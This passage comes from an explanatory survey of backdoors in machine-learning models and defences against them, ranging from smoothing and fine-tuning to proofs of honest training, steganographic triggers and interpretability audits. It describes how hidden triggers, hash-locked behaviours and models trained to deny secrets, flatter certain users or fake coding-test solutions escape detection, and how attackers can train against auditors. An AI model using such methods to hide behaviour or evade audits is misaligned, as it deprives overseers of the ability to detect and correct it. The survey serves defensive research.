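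The number of queries doesn't grow with the number of inputs n, and the client needs no labelled examples, whereas fitting a linear formula from scratch takes at least about n examples. But extending the line magnifies small errors. If the two answers in the example were 11.1 and 14.9, the result would be 3.5, so errors of 0.1 would produce an error of 0.5. With many inputs, random points tend to be far from x* and at similar distances from it, and the errors grow by a factor of about n. Guaranteeing a house price to within $2,000 from 100 numbers about the house requires a supplied model that is accurate to within $1 on nearly all houses.

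The trainer can still decide where the answer falls within that $2,000 margin. A refined method removes this bias by comparing the model with some labelled examples, if the noise in the labels isn't malicious. It also reduces the growth of errors to a factor of about n^0.9.

For polynomials of degree d, the client uses d + 1 points on the line and fits a curve instead of a straight line. The errors then grow by a factor of about (nd²)^d, which is 160,000 for 100 inputs and degree 2, ignoring constants. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove that any method that must approximate the true polynomial using only queries to the supplied model cannot avoid error growth of the form n^(cd), for a constant c.

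### How far real tasks are from this

All these methods assume that inputs are evenly distributed over a known region, but photographs aren't. A random point in the space of all possible images looks like static, and the client can't use a classifier's accuracy on photographs to judge its answers on static. Also, no one knows a formula for computing one photograph's label from the labels of a few random others.

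Mitigation needs the task to have some structure. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues show that if the right answers follow no pattern, querying the supplied model gives the client little more than the same number of labelled examples would. They also cite a 2009 theorem by Vitaly Feldman, which implies that mitigation can't in general beat learning from scratch if the inputs can have any distribution.

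The benefit may be small even where the methods apply. For example, a client who knows that house prices nearly follow a linear formula in 100 numbers could fit that formula directly with data from a few hundred sales. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and leave open whether any broader class of tasks matches real data, and whether a client who can also read the weights could do better.

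### Averaging over noisy copies

A client can use a simpler method, randomised smoothing, with any task where small changes to the input shouldn't matter much. They add random noise to the input many times and average the model's answers:

h̃(x) = average of h(x + σz).

Here z is a fresh list of standard Gaussian numbers each time, and σ sets the strength of the noise. Suppose the model's outputs lie between −1 and 1, and a trigger changes the input by a distance r. The noisy copies of the original and triggered inputs form overlapping clouds, so the model's average outputs over the two clouds can differ by at most 0.8 · r/σ. A trigger a tenth as large as σ can therefore move the average output by at most 0.08.

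This limit holds for every h, however maliciously it was designed. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore proposed smoothing in 2022 as a defence against their own backdoors. The averaged answers are accurate only on tasks where the right answer changes little over distances of about σ. The client can check their accuracy on test data.

The client has to know roughly how large the trigger is, because more noise covers larger triggers but makes ordinary answers worse. A trainer who knows σ can design the backdoor around it. Suppose σ is 10, so the noise shifts each pixel by about 10 on a scale from 0 to 255. A trigger that switches 20 pixels from black to white changes the image by a distance of 1,140, or 114 times σ, which is far too large for the guarantee to cover. The noise would scramble an ordinary digital signature, but not necessarily one protected by an error-correcting code. Goldwasser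 and colleagues warn that, in the extreme case, stopping the backdoor might take so much noise that the classifier becomes useless.

Smoothing also fails against a backdoor that needs no change to the input. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues imagine a tax authority that buys a model for spotting fraud from a supplier who has a secret list of favoured people. The supplier can make the model approve a favoured person's tax return and every input near it. This hardly affects overall accuracy, and averaging the model's answers over noisy copies of the return gives the same corrupt result. Random self-reduction, where it is possible, avoids this problem because its queries are spread over all possible inputs.

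### Training the model further

Many clients fine-tune a model, meaning they train it further on their own data, but this may not remove a backdoor. The 2022 proof shows that a network can be built so that further gradient descent leaves it completely unchanged. The trainer puts three copies of the network side by side and adds a final unit that takes a majority vote. Slightly changing any one weight affects at most one copy, so the other two still determine the result. The final unit also tolerates small changes to its own weights. The gradient is therefore zero for every weight, so gradient descent changes none of them.

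A client would probably notice this trick, because the model would learn nothing from their data. But most natural versions of the signature backdoor survive training on the client's data without it. Those data contain no valid signatures, so the checker always outputs "no". If its last unit outputs zero for everything below a threshold, the gradients of the checker's weights are also zero, and the checker stays intact while the rest of the network learns normally.

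The proof covers only losses that depend on the network's outputs. Many training programs also use weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step and could damage the checker. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether the backdoors hidden in random weights can be made to persist in the same way.

Choudhary and colleagues tested fine-tuning on their backdoored image classifiers. They retrained the last layers, the only ones their attack had altered, for 20 passes over roughly 400 to 700 clean images. This table shows how often the trigger worked before and after, and how often the same trigger fooled the original clean model:

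| Data | Network | Before | After | Clean model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Small convolutional | 99.5% | Over 99% | 0.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 93.5% | 40.3% | 1.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Vision Transformer | 99.6% | Over 99% | 18.6% |
| House numbers | Small convolutional | 75.5% | 71.1% | 28.6% |
| House numbers | ResNet-18 | 80.4% | 3.1% | 0.9% |
| House numbers | Vision Transformer | 95.5% | 63.6% | 0.4% |
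| Traffic signs | Small convolutional | 75.0% | 4.9% | 11.6% |
| Traffic signs | ResNet-18 | 60.8% | 21.9% | 2.8% |
| Traffic signs | Vision Transformer | 70.8% | 56.2% | 1.2% |

Fine-tuning almost removed the backdoor in two of the nine cases and hardly affected it in three. Accuracy on ordinary inputs does not indicate whether the backdoor is gone. On CIFAR-10, one pass of fine-tuning raised the small convolutional network's accuracy from 74.1% to 79.1%, close to the clean model's 80.2%, but the trigger still worked almost every time.

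A client who suspected this particular attack could do better by replacing the last layers with new ones trained from scratch. That would remove the planted direction completely, though the trigger might still work as an ordinary adversarial example. This wouldn't help if the trainer had also tampered with earlier layers.

A trigger that has stopped working may still have an effect on the weights. *Persistence of Backdoor-based Watermarks for Neural Networks* (Ngo, Heng and colleagues, 2025) studied five ways to mark a network's ownership by training it to give secret wrong labels to 200 images. Fine-tuning weakened all five. But when the researchers trained the networks again on the original training data, without any of the 200 images, the secret labels often came back, sometimes completely. They suggest that gentle fine-tuning moves the weights only a short way, so training on the original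 data can move them back. Recovery was less reliable after stronger fine-tuning or when the marked images were ordinary ones with text added. A malicious backdoor planted in the same way might also return if the client later trained on data from the supplier.

The client can instead train a new network from scratch on the supplied model's answers. This removes the signature backdoor for the same reason that testing can't find it. Without the private key, the client sees only the clean model's answers, so the copy can't contain any part of the signature checker.

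Training a copy is less reliable against backdoors that affect how a network treats other inputs. When Ngo, Heng and colleagues trained copies in this way, one marking scheme for ResNet-18, designed to survive copying, kept 65% to 69% of its secret labels with three of the four kinds of marked image. Training a copy also takes computing power and expertise, which the client may have wanted to do without.

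### Proof of honest training

A client who doesn't trust the trainer could demand proof that the trainer followed the agreed procedure. In the loan example, the bank would specify the training program and the data, and the company would return the classifier with a proof that it ran that program on those data. Cryptographers can construct such proofs so that checking one takes much less work than repeating the computation, but producing one takes considerably more work than the training.

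Such a proof doesn't stop the backdoors in random weights unless the random numbers can be trusted too. Goldwasser and colleagues list three ways to ensure this: the client can supply the numbers, the trainer can prove that they drew them correctly, or several parties can generate them together.

The third option can work like a coin toss between people who don't trust each other. Each party picks a random string of bits and commits to it, which fixes the string without revealing it. They then reveal their strings and combine them, writing 1 wherever an odd number of strings have a 1. If the client picks 0110 and the company picks 1010, the result is 1100. The result is random as long as one party picked at random, because the commitments stop anyone from changing their string after seeing the others.

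| What the trainer does | Proof of training alone | Proof and trusted random numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Adds a signature checker | Stops it | Stops it |
| Edits the finished weights | Stops it | Stops it |
| Draws random weights that contain a secret direction | Doesn't stop it | Stops it |
| Supplies training data that contain triggers | Doesn't stop it | Doesn't stop it |

Trusted random numbers should also stop the frozen-layer backdoor from *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, because a trainer who didn't plant a secret pattern would have to search for one like any outsider. In the cosine network, they would remove the secret key but leave the network just as fragile.

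Recent work has found ways to check training with less computation, but with weaker guarantees. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) write that zero-knowledge proofs of training are usually too slow to be practical. They cite one system that takes just under a second per update for a network with 10 million parameters, and large models have thousands of times as many. In their method, the trainer records a short fingerprint of the weights, the data and the state of the training program before and after every step. A checker repeats a random sample of steps to see whether the results match. With this method, training a language model with 2 billion parameters took at most 1.19 times as long.

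The sampling works best against cheating that takes many steps. If the checker repeats 1% of steps, a trainer who falsifies 500 of them escapes this test less than 1% of the time. A trainer who falsifies a single step escapes it 99% of the time, and one step might be enough to edit a backdoor into the weights. If the trainer records the fingerprints truthfully, they don't expose the edit, so the checker would have to repeat many more steps to catch it.

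Liu and Sharma also assume that the checker has the network's starting weights. A client who chose those weights would be partly protected against tampered random numbers, though training may use random numbers later as well. The fast version of the method relies on an obfuscated program that runs on the trainer's computer and signs the records. Liu and Sharma make the unproven engineering assumption that the trainer can't forge or alter the program's behaviour. They also offer a slower version that uses cryptographic proofs instead.

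*PoTS* (2025), short for "Proof-of-Training-Steps", describes a heuristic check for language models. An auditor compares the trainer's model with their own at the same steps of training and flags it if the two differ too much. The auditor sets the limit by measuring how much honest runs with different random numbers differ. This can catch a trainer who starts steering the model towards a backdoor in the first steps. It can't reliably catch a backdoor that has been proven white-box undetectable, because the proof covers all fast tests, including measuring a distance.

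All these checks compare the training with an agreed program. If the bank relies on the company's expertise and lets it choose the architecture, the data and the training program, a proof shows only that the company followed its own plan, and that plan may produce a backdoor. The bank could hire another expert to review the plan, but that expert would have to spot a few harmful examples among millions.

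## Secrets in language models

The triggers in loan applications and photographs are small changes to numbers, such as a few cents or one step of brightness. A language model reads tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list, and a token has no low-order digits to change. The smallest possible change is a different word or a misspelling, which a reader can see. This is why van Harskamp's signature backdoor for TinyBERT had to add 256 characters of gibberish to the text.

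### Triggers in ordinary-looking text

In *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, Kalavasis and colleagues get round this with steganography, which is the hiding of a message in something that looks ordinary. A steganographic function σ takes a prompt x and a secret string of bits m, and returns an altered prompt. A matching function σ⁻¹ recovers the string:

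σ⁻¹(σ(x, m)) = m, for every x and m.

In their illustration, a correct spelling stands for 0 and a common misspelling for 1. For example, "I received a seperate invoice and will definately pay tomorrow" contains four words that people often misspell, and carries the code 0110.

The backdoored model contains two language models, an honest one f and a malicious one f̂. It decodes every prompt t into a string σ⁻¹(t) and checks a secret condition E, which is met if the string opens the pseudorandom-generator lock from the general construction. The model responds as f would if E(σ⁻¹(t)) = 0 and as f̂ would if E(σ⁻¹(t)) = 1. One trigger therefore changes the model's whole behaviour, not just a single answer. For example, a student might use a trigger to make a university's assistant alter academic records.

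The theorem assumes that one-way functions, efficient iO and a steganographic function all exist. Under these assumptions, no fast inspector with white-box access can tell the backdoored model from an honest one that has also been obfuscated. The honest supplier would again have to pad its model, this time with enough idle gates to match a second language model.

The assumption about steganography is minimal, because the definition requires only that σ⁻¹ recovers the code. The altered prompt need not keep its meaning or look normal, so a function that replaced the prompt with the code written out in letters would satisfy the definition. In practice, hiding the code is the hard part. Encoding a 128-bit seed in misspellings takes at least 128 words that have a common misspelling, and about half of them would be misspelled. Choosing between synonyms such as "big" and "large" would look more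 natural, but still takes 128 choices.

The version for language models also leaves out the digital signature, so its triggers can be replicated. Every trigger contains the same seed, and anyone who can decode one triggered prompt can reuse that seed. In numerical inputs, the low-order digits can hold a signature of the high-order ones, but adding a signature to text changes the text being signed. An attacker who encoded the signature in typos could perhaps sign the correctly spelled version, but Kalavasis and colleagues leave open even how to define non-replicability for language models.

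They suggest a simple defence in which another language model corrects typos in the prompt before it reaches the suspect model, but they expect attackers to find ways round it. For instance, a code made of synonyms would survive a spelling check, though probably not a full paraphrase.

### Behaviour that nobody can trigger

Nobody can run indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) on a language model today. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* describes a more direct construction from 2024, in which Draguns and colleagues built cryptographic functions into the weights of a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models. No polynomial-time attacker can bring out the hidden behaviour without the key, even with white-box access.

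This uses the same principle as the obfuscated password check described earlier. The transformer's layers compute a hash of part of the prompt and compare it with a stored hash, so reading every weight doesn't reveal the password. Gradients don't help an attacker find it either, because a nearly correct password produces a hash as different from the stored one as any other wrong password does. The password has to be long and random, or an attacker could guess it.

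An evaluator can therefore test such a model for years without seeing the hidden behaviour. But they may well notice that some of its layers compute a hash function, and there is no obvious reason why ordinary training on text would produce one. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* notes that the construction isn't fully white-box undetectable. An evaluator who finds these layers can reject the model or try to remove them, without learning what the hidden behaviour is.

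Being unable to trigger a backdoor is thus a weaker property than being unable to notice it. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, points out that anyone who recovers a trigger has also detected the backdoor, since they can try the trigger out. A truly undetectable backdoor therefore also keeps its trigger hidden, but a backdoor with a hidden trigger may be easy to spot:

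| Construction | Can an inspector with the weights trigger it? | Can they notice it? |
|---|---|---|
| Signature checker | No | Yes |
| Cryptographic functions in transformer weights | No | Possibly |
| Steganographic trigger in an obfuscated model | No, if the theorem's assumptions hold | No, if honest models are obfuscated too |

### A secret word learned from hints

Most secrets in language models come from ordinary training and involve no cryptography. The simplest test case, which is unrelated to the Taboo Trap, is based on Taboo, a party game in which players describe a word without saying it.

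In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned 20 copies of Gemma 2 9B, a Google model with about 9 billion parameters, on conversations in which an assistant gives hints about a word. Each copy had a different word. The user never guesses correctly, so the word doesn't appear in the training data and the model has to infer it from the hints.

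The researchers then tried to extract the words, with and without access to the weights. A language model converts its last layer's activations into a probability for each possible next token. The logit lens, a white-box method, applies the same conversion to an earlier layer. In the model whose word was "smile", that word had a high probability around layers 30 to 37, although the model never output it. Another method uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the activations as a combination of a few features, chosen from about 16,000. Many of the 16,000 match recognisable concepts.

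| Method | Access needed | Words found in at least one of ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for the word | Queries | 0% |
| Prompts designed to trick the model | Queries | 17.5% |
| Starting the model's answer with words like "My secret word is" | Queries | 15% |
| The same, after three turns of the game | Queries | 70% |
| Letting another model guess from the hints | Queries | 95% |
| Logit lens, best candidate | Weights | 35% |
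| Logit lens, best five candidates | Weights | 75% |
| Sparse autoencoder, best candidate | Weights | 35% |
| Sparse autoencoder, best five candidates | Weights | 55% |

Guessing from the hints worked best, which is unsurprising because good hints are supposed to give the word away. The figures for five candidates also allow up to 50 guesses per word, so they aren't directly comparable with the others.

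In October, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) published a larger study, *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*. They trained new Taboo models on the words "gold", "moon" and "flag", and added two other kinds of secret. Some models learned to give advice suited to a woman, or to a man, while denying that they knew the user's gender. Others, based on the larger Llama 3.3 70B, learned to follow an instruction written in Base64 without revealing it. Base64 has no key and anyone can decode it, although the researchers call these instructions encrypted.

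A small model, the auditor, had to work out each secret from a single exchange and the output of one extraction method. The figures for the Base64 instruction are similarity scores out of 100 for the best of five guesses, and the others are success rates.

| What the auditor received | Taboo word, after asking for a hint | Taboo word, after asking for the secret | User's gender, after asking for it | Base64 instruction, after asking for it |
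|---|---|---|---|---|
| The exchange alone | 42% | 1% | 50% | 13 |
| Logit lens | 84% | 4% | 66% | 21 |
| Tokens most similar to the activations | 85% | 3% | 58% | 52 |
| Sparse autoencoder, as tokens | 85% | 3% | 61% | 42 |
| Sparse autoencoder, as descriptions | 62% | 1% | 87% | 26 |
| An answer begun for the model | Not tested | 4% | 95% | 96 |
| The user's side, written by the model | Not tested | 7% | 98% | 97 |

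White-box methods doubled the auditor's success rate at finding the Taboo word when the model was giving hints. When the researchers read the same activations in the original Gemma model, the rate fell to between 9% and 30%, so the useful signal came from the fine-tuning. None of the methods worked well when someone asked for the word directly, because the model can refuse without using the word, which then often doesn't show up in the activations. These methods can read the secret only while the model is using it, even though the weights always contain it. An auditor can therefore ask for a hint instead.

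The methods in the last two rows don't need access to the model's weights, and they extracted the other two secrets almost every time. Models seem to learn secrecy mainly as a habit of the assistant's answers, so it weakens when the model writes the user's messages. Secrecy can also depend on the language. The Taboo training had strongly suppressed one English word, and asking for the word in another language worked noticeably better.

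Cywiński and colleagues also made the test harder than in an earlier draft. They first trained the Taboo and gender models only on data related to their secrets, which left traces that made white-box methods look unrealistically good at finding the Taboo word. For the final versions, they added ten times as much unrelated conversation to the training data. These are still simple secrets from one round of fine-tuning, and the researchers acknowledge that a capable questioner might uncover them in a longer conversation.

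### Audits for hidden behaviour

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested auditors on a wider range of secrets. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Half the models learned the behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. The researchers then gave every model either weaker or stronger training against confessing.

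Another AI model, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each one and submitted ten guesses. With conversation alone, one of the ten was right in 35.5% of runs. The best addition, a tool that gave the model many varied pieces of text to continue, raised this to 58% without access to the weights. White-box tools raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. On models with the stronger training, they made the results slightly worse.

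These figures partly measure the investigator's skill. In one case, a sparse autoencoder revealed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, a good clue that the model faked solutions to coding tests. The investigator asked general questions about puzzles and missed it. A more capable investigator might get more out of access to the weights.

One behaviour worked much like a backdoor, with the user's employer as the trigger. The model gave only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. Conversation rarely revealed this, and no white-box tool helped. When the investigator had the model write users' messages, it wrote as users who claimed to work at Anthropic, and the investigator found the behaviour in 29 of 32 runs on models with weaker training against confessing. But on models that had learned from conversations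 and had the stronger training, the average success rate was 22.2%, and no tool improved on conversation alone by more than 2.1 points.

*Trigger in the Haystack*, a scanner from Microsoft, also uses training data that models have memorized. It tries to make a model reproduce the training examples that installed a backdoor, then looks for unusual outputs and internal patterns. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), it detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produced a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters.

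The scanner depends on the model having memorised those examples. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, found only weak evidence of such memorisation in a backdoored model of their own. Their method starts with a public model that they assume is clean and trains it to imitate the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts contain no triggers, so the imitation learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not the hidden one. The auditor then runs both models on a large set of other prompts and looks for the prompts where their activations differ most.

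One backdoored model quoted Voldemort whenever a user wrote obsessively about Harry Potter. Other prompts about Harry Potter also stood out, so an auditor could use them to work towards the trigger. Across eight backdoored models, the method's ranking of prompts scored between 0.40 and 0.85, where 1 is ideal and a random order scored 0.17 to 0.31. This test was somewhat easier than a real audit, because the researchers made sure that a few of the 518 groups of prompts were on topics close to the triggers.

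The lowest score was for a model triggered by a fixed string of characters, which has few natural neighbours. A password checked by a hash function has none, so this method couldn't lead an auditor towards it. But the layers that compute the hash would run on every prompt, and the imitation might fail to match them anywhere. The auditor could then notice that something was wrong without getting closer to the trigger.

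### Reading a trigger from the weights alone

Khilar examines the suspect model's weights without running the model. The auditor needs the original model and about five harmless fine-tuned versions of it. They subtract the original weights from the suspect's and measure how strongly the changes in the early layers act on each token in the vocabulary. They do the same for the harmless versions, then rank the tokens by how far the suspect's score exceeds the harmless average.

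The comparison is necessary because all fine-tuning tends to amplify the same directions. The rankings from two unrelated harmless versions had a correlation of 0.78. With the comparison, the method picked "ledger" out of 49,152 tokens for a model whose trigger was "Quartz ledger:". It also ranked one of the trigger's tokens first for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two models, each with well under a billion parameters.

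Khilar then tried to defeat the method. The most effective attack added the auditor's score to the training loss as a penalty. The method failed on all eight models trained this way, while the backdoor still worked every time and ordinary accuracy didn't change. The trigger still ranked first in some parts of each network, so a better way of combining the scores might find it, although an attacker could then train against that method too.

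It is also unclear whether such methods work on large models. Khilar cites a related technique that only classifies models as poisoned or clean, and its AUC fell from 1.00 at 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 at 7 billion.

Auditors who already have prompts that trigger a behaviour can also suppress it. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) describes three objectives planted in each of two models, one of which was to promote a fictional dessert brand. The researchers compared activations on prompts that did and didn't trigger each objective, found the features responsible, and suppressed them. The rate at which the objectives appeared fell from 100% to zero.

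### Could ordinary training produce a cryptographic secret?

None of these learned secrets has the cryptographic protection of a hash function or iO, so a better tool could expose even the ones that have resisted every tool so far.

Kaneko proved that mislabelled examples can't install a trigger rule that is hard to learn. This holds even if the rule has a secret key. If the key is in the prompt, a defender who sees all the model's inputs can read it. If it is in the weights, it got there through the labels, so the theorem still applies. The argument also covers poisoned human feedback, but not an attacker who edits the weights, as Draguns and colleagues do, or who tampers with the random numbers.

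The theorem leaves room for two kinds of secret that might be almost as troublesome. One is a long random passphrase, which a model can easily learn to respond to but no auditor will ever guess. An auditor without example triggers must get the passphrase from the weights. Nothing in training favors storing it as a hash, so it is more like a password kept in plain text, in a file that nobody yet knows how to read reliably.

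The other possibility arises because the theorem is only about recognising triggers, not making them. If training could install a signature check, the defender might learn the check and still be unable to trigger the backdoor.

Gradient descent seems unlikely to discover such a check by itself, because it works through small improvements and a half-correct signature check is useless. But a model that can run programs wouldn't need to learn the calculation. An attacker could try to train it to pass suspicious-looking strings to standard signature software and obey any message that passes. Kaneko's theorem doesn't apply here because it excludes systems that rely on outside programs. An auditor might notice the model doing this, or find the public key and the calls to the software, but couldn't trigger the behaviour without the private key.
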